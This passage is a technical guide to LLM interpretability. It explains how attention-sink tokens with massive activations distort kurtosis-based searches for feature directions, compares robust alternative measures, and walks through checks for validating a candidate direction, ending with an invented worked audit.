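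Sink tokens have this effect if the covariance used for whitening includes them. If they are very far from the ordinary tokens, whitening leaves them at about 32 standard deviations and the ordinary tokens close to zero. Each sink token adds about 31 to the sum of $G$, or 0.03 when averaged over 1,024 tokens, and the ordinary tokens add almost nothing. Since the average can't fall below zero, this direction has more than 90 per cent of the largest possible gap on the heavy-tailed side.

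Changing the function does not help. The bell-shaped function has the same problem, even though it never exceeds 1 and so no token can dominate the average.

| Distance of the sink tokens | Log-cosh, scaled with all tokens | Log-cosh, scaled with ordinary tokens | Bell function, scaled with all tokens | Bell function, scaled with ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sink tokens | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
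| 10 | 0.356 | 0.383 | 0.723 | 0.706 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.471 | 0.955 | 0.706 |
| No limit | 0.031 | no limit | 0.999 | 0.706 |

The table gives the average of each function over all tokens, including the sink tokens, with $e^{-u^2/2}$ as the bell function. If the mean and variance come from all tokens, both averages move far from their Gaussian values. If they come from ordinary tokens only, the bell function's average stays within 0.001 of its Gaussian value, however far away the sink tokens are. The log-cosh average still moves, but in the opposite direction, because the sink tokens add to it without shrinking the other tokens' values.

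Virta and Nordhausen write that "FastICA will never be robust", whatever function it uses, because it whitens with the ordinary covariance matrix. The log-cosh function in Liu and Han's fits therefore gives little protection from sink tokens by itself. Their row normalisation helps more. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 evenly spread channels, it limits $a$ to about 28, where log-cosh is about 0.25. The gap is smaller than in the last row of the table, but a search for non-Gaussian directions would still find it easily.

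The same problem affects Friedman's index, another projection pursuit index, which Fischer and colleagues include in their software. The index compares the density of the projections with a Gaussian density and gives more weight to the centre than to the tails. Friedman designed it to find clusters without being misled by outliers. But the software always divides each variable by its ordinary standard deviation first, so distant sink tokens can still distort the centre.

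Robust estimators can also estimate the mean and covariance without a list of outliers. *Is This Normal?* (Calvi, Laa and Cook, 2025) uses one of these, the minimum covariance determinant, to describe normal summer weather before looking for unusual years. Its data have 16 variables and 68 years. The calculation would take far more computation with thousands of channels. Where a list of sink tokens exists, excluding those tokens gives a covariance free of their influence with much less computation.

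### A sink, a rare word and a broad topic

A constructed example shows what each measure finds. All three directions have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each has one group of tokens shifted away from zero:

- **The sink direction** has one sink token in 1,024, at 93 standard deviations. This is the distance along a typical random direction in LLaMA2-7B.
- **The word direction** responds to a word that also makes up one token in 1,024, at 35 standard deviations. This is close to the earlier estimate for the component that detects "after".
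- **The topic direction** responds to 5 per cent of tokens, at 4 standard deviations.

To keep the example simple, the sink tokens have ordinary values along the word and topic directions. The variance for log-cosh is computed over all tokens.

| Measure | Pure noise | Sink | Rare word | Broad topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis, all tokens | 0 | 810 | 300 | 2.8 |
| Excess kurtosis, sink tokens excluded | 0 | 0 | 300 | 2.8 |
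| Kurtosis capped at 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Crow and Siddiqui | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Moors | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Hogg | 0 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Log-cosh (lower means heavier tails) | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Capped kurtosis and the two quantile ratios rank the topic first and give the sink and the word the same score. They remove the sink's advantage only by treating the word as an outlier too. Hogg's measure and L-kurtosis are a compromise, but they help little here because both still rank the sink first and the word last. Log-cosh gives the same order as ordinary kurtosis.

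None of the measures applied to all tokens ranks the word above the sink. Kurtosis does so once the sink tokens are excluded, because the exclusion list adds information that the projections don't contain. A measure unaffected by one token in a thousand will also miss a real feature active on one token in a thousand, unless something other than projection size distinguishes the feature from the sink.

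Crow and Siddiqui's measure is poorly suited to a search that relies on rarity. A word that makes up much less than 2.5 per cent of the text would hardly affect the ranking, and nearly all words in the vocabulary are that rare.

### Matching the measure to the search

If a researcher has a reliable list of sink tokens and wants to find rare features, ordinary kurtosis on the remaining tokens is the better choice. A robust measure is better when the list is uncertain, or when the researcher is looking for topics, genres and other patterns that affect several per cent of tokens. In those cases, capped kurtosis and Crow and Siddiqui's ratio are safer than L-kurtosis on raw activations.

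Researchers can also move the quantiles in Crow and Siddiqui's measure. If the outermost quantiles cut off a share $\alpha$ of tokens at each end, the ratio responds to groups larger than $\alpha$ but hardly at all to smaller ones, so $\alpha$ can be set just above the share of sink tokens. One sink token in each piece of 4,096 tokens makes up 0.024 per cent of the sample, which allows an $\alpha$ as low as 0.05 per cent. At that setting, the calculated score is about 23 for the word direction above and about 0.1 for a noise direction with sink tokens. Longer pieces reduce the share of sink tokens, so a robust measure can find rarer features.

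This works only if the sink tokens are rarer than $\alpha$. If each piece contains three of them instead of one, they make up 0.073 per cent of the sample and the quantile falls among them. The score then jumps to a level that depends on their distance, just as it does for the word. The sample must also be large enough to estimate such an extreme quantile. In a million tokens, 500 lie beyond the quantile on each side, but in 10,000 only five do.

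Quantile ratios work better for ranking a fixed list of directions than for searching over all directions. A small change in direction can change which token sits at the quantile, and there is no simple update rule like those for kurtosis or log-cosh. Computing the ratio also requires sorting the projections for every direction, or at least building a fine histogram of them, whereas kurtosis needs only four running sums.

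Kim and White recommend routinely calculating robust measures alongside the standard ones. In a feature search, if excess kurtosis is in the hundreds but the Crow and Siddiqui score is near zero, the whole result comes from a small share of the tokens, which the researcher then has to inspect. If both scores are clearly above zero, the direction may respond to a group making up several per cent of the tokens, like the topic in the example, or it may have heavy tails throughout.

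A direction with low kurtosis but a high value on Crow and Siddiqui's measure can also be a feature. If a direction responds to a fifth of all tokens at 4 standard deviations, its excess kurtosis is only 0.13, so a ranking by kurtosis would place it among the noise. Crow and Siddiqui's measure gives 0.58, almost as much as for the heavy-tailed $t$ distribution.

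## Testing whether a surviving direction is a feature

A direction that still has high kurtosis after cleaning may respond to a word or an idea, or its extreme values may all come from a few sink tokens that the exclusion list missed or from one unusual document. The checks below run from those that reuse stored projections to those that need new text, another model or human judgement. Scores given without a source are calculated by assuming that ordinary tokens have Gaussian projections.

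### Removing the most extreme tokens

The quickest check is to recompute the kurtosis after removing the 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens whose projections lie farthest from the median. The table shows the results for five made-up directions in a sample of a million tokens.

| What supplies the tail | All tokens | Without top 10 | Without top 100 | Without top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 missed sink tokens at 93 standard deviations | 340 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
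| A string repeated 60 times, at 60 | 520 | 460 | 0 | 0 |
| A word that occurs 1,000 times, at 35 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 977 first tokens at 93 | 810 | 820 | 890 | 0 |
| A word that occurs 5,000 times, at 20 | 85 | 85 | 86 | 91 |

The check shows roughly how many tokens the score depends on. If removing the top 10 tokens eliminates the score, those tokens produced it. They could be occurrences of a rare name, but ten examples are too few to label a direction reliably, so the researcher needs a larger sample.

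The check can't distinguish a word from a sink when the two account for about the same number of tokens. Removing tokens can even raise the score, as it does when the exclusion list is incomplete. Random directions used for comparison also have to be scored without their own top tokens, because removing the top 1,000 lowers the score of a pure noise direction from 0 to about −0.09.

Tokens from the same document are often related, so it helps to repeat the check by removing whole documents. A feature that appears in hundreds of documents should survive removing the ten that contribute most.

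### Reading the tail

The next step is to find which tokens produce the tail. The researcher takes the few hundred tokens with the largest shares of the fourth moment and lists each token's text, document, position in the model's input, vector length and cosine with the sink direction. Adding up the shares by word, document and position then shows whether a single word, document or position dominates.

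If $c_i$ is token $i$'s share, a single number summarises how widely the tail is spread:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i c_i^2} .$$

The formula gives 1,000 for a thousand tokens with equal shares. If one token supplies half of the fourth moment, it gives less than 4, however many tokens supply the rest. The formula also works for documents, with each document's share being the sum of its tokens' shares.

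Tokens at the two ends of the distribution need separate lists. A direction can have large positive values on one kind of token and large negative values on an unrelated kind, in which case a single label would fit neither kind.

### Random directions on the cleaned data

A score of 20 means little unless the researcher knows how random directions score on the same tokens. The researcher therefore has to score the random directions with the same exclusion list, normalisation and sample size as the candidate.

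The number of random directions also matters. If $M$ candidates are no better than random, about $M/(N+1)$ of them will still score higher than all $N$ random directions. For 16,384 SAE decoder vectors, that is about 16 on average with 1,000 random directions and 0.5 with 32,768.

A more specific baseline tests for leftover sink tokens. If the candidate has a cosine of $c$ with the sink direction $u$, the researcher draws random unit vectors $r$ at right angles to $u$ and scores

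$$v' = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r .$$

The candidate can be compared with random directions that have the same overlap with the sink direction. If these directions score as high, leftover sink tokens are enough to explain the candidate's score.

Neither baseline is suitable for a direction found by maximising non-Gaussianity, because such a search finds high scores even in pure noise. The researcher can instead run the same search on Gaussian data with the same mean, covariance and number of tokens as the real data.

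### A second corpus

The researcher keeps the direction fixed and computes its projections on a corpus from a different source. This shows whether the direction depends on memorised strings or odd documents, because they are unlikely to appear in both corpora.

The kurtosis may differ between the two corpora even if the direction is a good feature. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000 in one corpus and one in 4,000 in the other, at 35 standard deviations in both. The direction's kurtosis falls from 300 to about 220. A better test compares which tokens lie in the tail and how far out they are.

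A direction that works equally well on every corpus may still come from sink tokens rather than a feature, because every corpus has first tokens. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the same three channels had the largest values at the sink token in ten unrelated passages.

### Changing the length of the texts

A researcher can test whether a direction tracks first-token sinks or a particular word by cutting the same documents into pieces of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and scoring the direction on each version. The length of the pieces changes the share of tokens that are first-token sinks, but not the share that are a given word.

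| What supplies the tail | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens, no limit on distance | 251 | 1,019 | 4,091 |
| First tokens at 93 standard deviations | 240 | 810 | 1,900 |
| One sink token per piece, at 29 | 150 | 210 | 120 |
| First tokens at 10 | 19 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| A word, one token in 1,000, at 35 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The maximum score that first tokens can produce grows almost in proportion to sequence length. When first tokens have extreme values on a direction, its score rises with this maximum, while the word's score stays the same.

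At smaller distances, making sink tokens rarer affects the score differently. Sink tokens at 10 standard deviations add little to the variance, so the score falls as they become rarer. At 29, about where LLaMA2-7B's delimiter lies on a typical random direction, the score rises and then falls. A researcher with only these three numbers might well mistake the delimiter for a word.

Dividing by a spread that the sink tokens hardly affect removes this ambiguity. With the median $m$ and the median-based spread $s$ used earlier for capped kurtosis, the measure is

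$$T(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i-m}{s}\right)^4 - 3 .$$

If every piece of $L$ tokens contains one sink token at a distance of $a$ standard deviations, $T$ is about $a^4/L$, so quadrupling $L$ divides $T$ by four. At $a = 29$, $T$ is about 2,760 for $L = 256$, 690 for $L = 1{,}024$ and 170 for $L = 4{,}096$. For the word, $T$ is about 1,500 at every length.

The test should use the cleaned sample. On raw activations, even a perfect word detector usually overlaps a little with the sink direction, so its score changes with length too.

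Several situations can defeat the test:

- **Sinks at many delimiters.** In models such as Mistral-7B, longer texts contain more sink tokens, so their share may hardly change. If they make up one token in 100, their highest possible score is 95 at every length. Mixtral's sink tokens lie mostly early in the text, so that model probably falls somewhere in between.
- **Features of openings.** A direction that responds to titles also fires about once per document. Moving the cuts separates the two cases, because a sink moves to the new first token and a title feature stays with the title.
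- **Features that need context.** Longer pieces give ordinary tokens more text to draw on, which can change their activations. A topic detector's score may rise for that reason alone.
- **Short context limits.** GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so its researchers would have to use shorter pieces, such as 64, 256 and 1,024.

When the test fails, the list of tail tokens and their cosines with the sink direction is more reliable.

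### Models without massive activations

Another way to test a direction is to look for its counterpart in a model with few or no massive activations. Researchers have trained several such models, but they measured the improvement in different ways, and none of the measurements below is the kurtosis of a direction across tokens.

Sun and colleagues report only the sizes of the largest activations in their GPT-2 with extra learned keys and values, not the kurtosis. These sizes grow gradually with depth.

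Kaul and colleagues changed the attention softmax and the optimiser. Their softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1, which lets the head attend to nothing. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before Adam rescales them, so that the rescaling no longer favours individual channels. They trained GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters with each combination of softmax and optimiser. Kurtosis here is computed across the channels of one token, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

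| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token gets the most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 515 | 142 | 53% of cases |
| Changed softmax | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| Changed optimiser | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 2% |

The softmax change removes the attention sink but not the outliers at other tokens. The optimiser change mostly does the reverse. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 elsewhere, and perplexity stayed practically the same.

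OrthoAdam appears to have shrunk the outliers, not only rotated them off the channel axes. Lower kurtosis alone wouldn't show this, because a rotation can bring kurtosis over channels down to 3. But the largest first-token value in the 1.4-billion-parameter model also fell, from about 56,800 to 182. If that model has about 2,000 channels, a rotation that spread the old value evenly over all of them would still leave about 1,270 in each, because rotation preserves a vector's length.

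He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity stayed at 13.9 and the kurtosis over channels, after averaging over tokens, never rose much above 20. They describe the reduction as up to four orders of magnitude. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which limits kurtosis to between 1 and the number of channels, because a model this size has far fewer than 10,000 channels.

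Gated attention is the most widely tested of these changes. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The gate can therefore bring a head's output close to zero when that output isn't useful. With gating, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. They don't report kurtosis for this comparison.

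Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained models of the Pythia-410M design with and without such a gate. With the gate, attention to the first token fell from 8.4 to 1.3 per cent, and their measure of massive activations fell from 320 to 67. The remaining activations could still disturb a kurtosis score, so the gated model still needs the cleaning step.

Park and colleagues used a similar approach in 2025, called outlier-safe pre-training. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park's team replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring individual channels, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) says that Park's team uses excess kurtosis as a signature of outliers. That paper measures the kurtosis of a model's weights, which rises from 1.2 to 27.9 and then falls later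 in training. Because this kurtosis is computed over weights, it can't be compared with any of the figures above.

Even a model with no massive activations can have a sink direction. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's vector is always the same. In a model with activations spread evenly across 4,096 channels, a marker vector of ordinary length lies about 64 standard deviations out along its own direction, as it does after row normalisation. Using a model without massive activations corrects the random baseline, but the sample should still exclude first tokens.

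A retrained model is an imperfect control because retraining changes more than the outliers. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. No two shared any of their three largest sink channels. The number of sink channels, the layer where they form and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. A direction from one model therefore has no meaning in another model's coordinates, so the researcher has to match directions by the tokens they respond to.

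The new training method can also change what the model learns. Qiu and colleagues found that gating lowered average perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion parameters. It also let a smaller model train at a learning rate that made the standard version diverge. If a feature is missing from the gated model, the cause could be the missing sink or any of these other differences.

Comparing two standard models trained with different seeds shows how often features lack a match by chance. If 60 per cent of one model's features have a match in the other, a similar share in the outlier-free model would be no reason for suspicion. A match in the outlier-free model is good evidence that massive activations did not create the direction, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that they did.

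### Testing what the direction means

A direction can pass all these checks and still have no clear meaning. Labelling usually starts from the strongest examples, which can make the label too narrow. A direction whose top 20 tokens are all "kilograms" may respond to every unit of measurement, or to any noun after a number.

The annotator should see examples from the whole range, for instance 20 tokens from each of five bands between the median and the maximum, and some from the opposite tail. The annotator writes a label from half of these examples. A second person, who doesn't know the projections, then uses the label to predict which of the remaining tokens have strong projections. This gives two error rates: how often tokens with strong projections fail to match the label, and how often tokens that match it have weak projections.

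Matched prompts test the label more strictly. Each pair contains one sentence that should activate the direction and one that should not, with as little else changed as possible. The ICA Lens audits used sentences of this kind. Ideally, both sentences contain the same target word in the same position, so that neither the word nor its position can explain a difference in activation.

Short prompts are risky because of sink tokens. If the target is the first word in only one of the two sentences, it may carry massive activations there and not in the other. The same can happen with the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. It is safer to begin both sentences with the same neutral text and place the target well after it.

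The last test changes the activations and observes the model's output. To remove the direction's signal from a token, the researcher sets its projection to the ordinary tokens' median $m$:

$$h' = h + \big(m - \langle v,h\rangle\big)\,v .$$

If the direction $v$ matters for unit words, removing it should make predictions after unit words worse and barely change predictions elsewhere. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations of other tokens should move predictions the opposite way. For comparison, the researcher shifts the same tokens' activations by the same distance along random directions. The sink tokens must stay unchanged in all of these tests.

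Intervening on a feature should change the predictions its label describes, whereas damaging a part the whole model depends on will make nearly all predictions worse. The size of the effect is therefore not enough to show that a direction is a feature.

### Whether the sink direction is a feature

The sink direction is a hard case for these tests because it has one of the largest causal effects in the model. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the four largest activations of a small GPT model to zero reduced its accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent. With four random activations set to zero instead, accuracy was 64 per cent. In Pythia-160M, removing the top six reduced accuracy from 41 to 21 per cent, and removing six random ones reduced it by less than one percentage point.

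Researchers can also describe what the direction does, at least in some models. When Li removed the attention sink from Llama-3-8B by fixing its three massive channels, tokens' attention to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed. The freed attention spread widely over the other tokens. This fits the idea that the sink gives idle heads somewhere to attend.

Fahradyan and colleagues argue that large values have another function, which is to move a network's internal state away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. In their GPT model, 59 per cent of predictions survived a deliberate attack on the input, but only 2 per cent did after the four largest activations were removed. Large values could serve both functions, and neither requires the direction to represent a property of the text.

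The main argument against calling the direction a feature is that its values are nearly constant. Models work just as well when these values are replaced by their averages, so the exact sizes carry little information. Sun and colleagues compare them to the bias term of a linear layer, a fixed number that the layer adds regardless of its input. A bias is not usually called a feature, even when removing it badly damages the model. The GPT-2 with extra keys and values supports the comparison, because ordinary learned parameters replaced the massive activations in that model.

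Constancy alone doesn't show whether a direction is a feature. A perfect detector for the word "after" might also have the same value each time it fires. Replacing those values with their average would then do no harm, even though the detector still gives the model information about whether the word is present.

It is therefore better to compare the on-off patterns of a sink direction and a word detector. If one token in 1,024 is a sink token, knowing whether each token is a sink gives about 0.011 bits of information per token, almost the same as for a word that makes up one token in 1,000. But in LLaMA2-13B, only the first token is a sink token, so a token's position already determines whether it is a sink. The sink pattern is the same in every text and can't be used to tell texts apart, whereas a word detector can separate texts that contain the word from those that don't.

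This argument is weaker for models such as LLaMA2-70B and Pythia-1.4B, where the positions or sizes of the massive activations depend partly on the text, so the direction carries a little information about content.

Whether the sink direction counts as a feature depends on the purpose of the search. A search for the variables a model uses should include it, with a label such as "first token of the input". In a search for directions that describe the text, it belongs in a separate category. Its high kurtosis is real in both cases, but that is no reason to trust the scores of directions that merely overlap with it.

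### A worked audit

The direction, model and results in this example are invented. The first token and the first delimiter of each text are sink tokens. The sample is 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. To keep the arithmetic simple, all tokens in a group have the same projection, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary tokens.

| Group | Tokens | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens | 1,000 | 60 |
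| First delimiters | 1,000 | 18 |
| Unit words such as "kilograms" | 800 | 25 |
| Tokens in one parts catalogue | 30 | 50 |
| All others | 1,021,170 | Gaussian around 0 |

At first, the researcher doesn't know about these groups and sees only a raw score of 451. The following scores are calculated from the table above.

| Sample | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 451 |
| Without first tokens | 165 |
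| Without first tokens and first delimiters | 198 |
| Also without the top 10 | 179 |
| Also without the top 100 | 132 |
| Also without the top 1,000 | 0 |
| Without the sink tokens and the catalogue | 136 |

First tokens supply 96 per cent of the raw fourth moment. Removing them leaves a kurtosis score of 165, and removing the delimiters as well raises it to 198. The score rises because the delimiters supplied about 17 per cent of both the remaining fourth moment and variance, and kurtosis divides the fourth moment by the square of the variance.

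The score survives removing the top 100 tokens, so it doesn't depend on a handful of them. But $N_{\text{eff}}$ is only 196, because thirty tokens from a single parts catalogue supply 37 per cent of the cleaned fourth moment. Without them, $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises to 816 and the score falls to 136. Almost all the remaining large projections come from unit words.

The best of 10,000 random directions scores 1.4 on the same cleaned tokens. Random directions that match the surviving direction's overlap with the sink direction do no better.

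The raw score rises with text length, from 176 with 256-token pieces to 451 with 1,024 tokens and 576 with 4,096. The cleaned score, without the catalogue, is about 136 at all three lengths, so the exclusion list has removed whatever depended on text length.

In a second corpus, a collection of news reports, unit words are less than half as common as in the first, and the score is 81. The unit words still lie 25 standard deviations from the mean, and no other group of tokens appears in the tail.

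The strongest examples are all weights, so the annotator labels the direction "units of weight". Examples from the middle of the activation range include litres and miles. The researcher then tests "The parcel weighed four pounds" and "The parcel cost four pounds", each after the same opening sentence. The direction responds to "pounds" in both, so the annotator changes the label to "a unit after a number".

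Testing the new label requires new sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "The wall was two feet thick" with "The bird stood on two feet", which keeps "feet" and the number before it the same. In 37 of 40 such pairs, the projection onto the direction is higher when the word is a unit of measurement.

Setting the projection of 200 unit words to the ordinary median raises the model's next-token loss by 0.18, compared with 0.02 for equal shifts along random directions. Adding the direction to "feet" in the sentence about the bird raises the probability that the next word is "high", "long" or "deep" from 1 to 9 per cent.

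The direction is a feature for units after numbers in the two kinds of English text tested. The researcher reports a score of 136, since the raw score of 451 mostly measured the first tokens. The researcher also describes the excluded tokens and the catalogue, and lists the three failed pairs.
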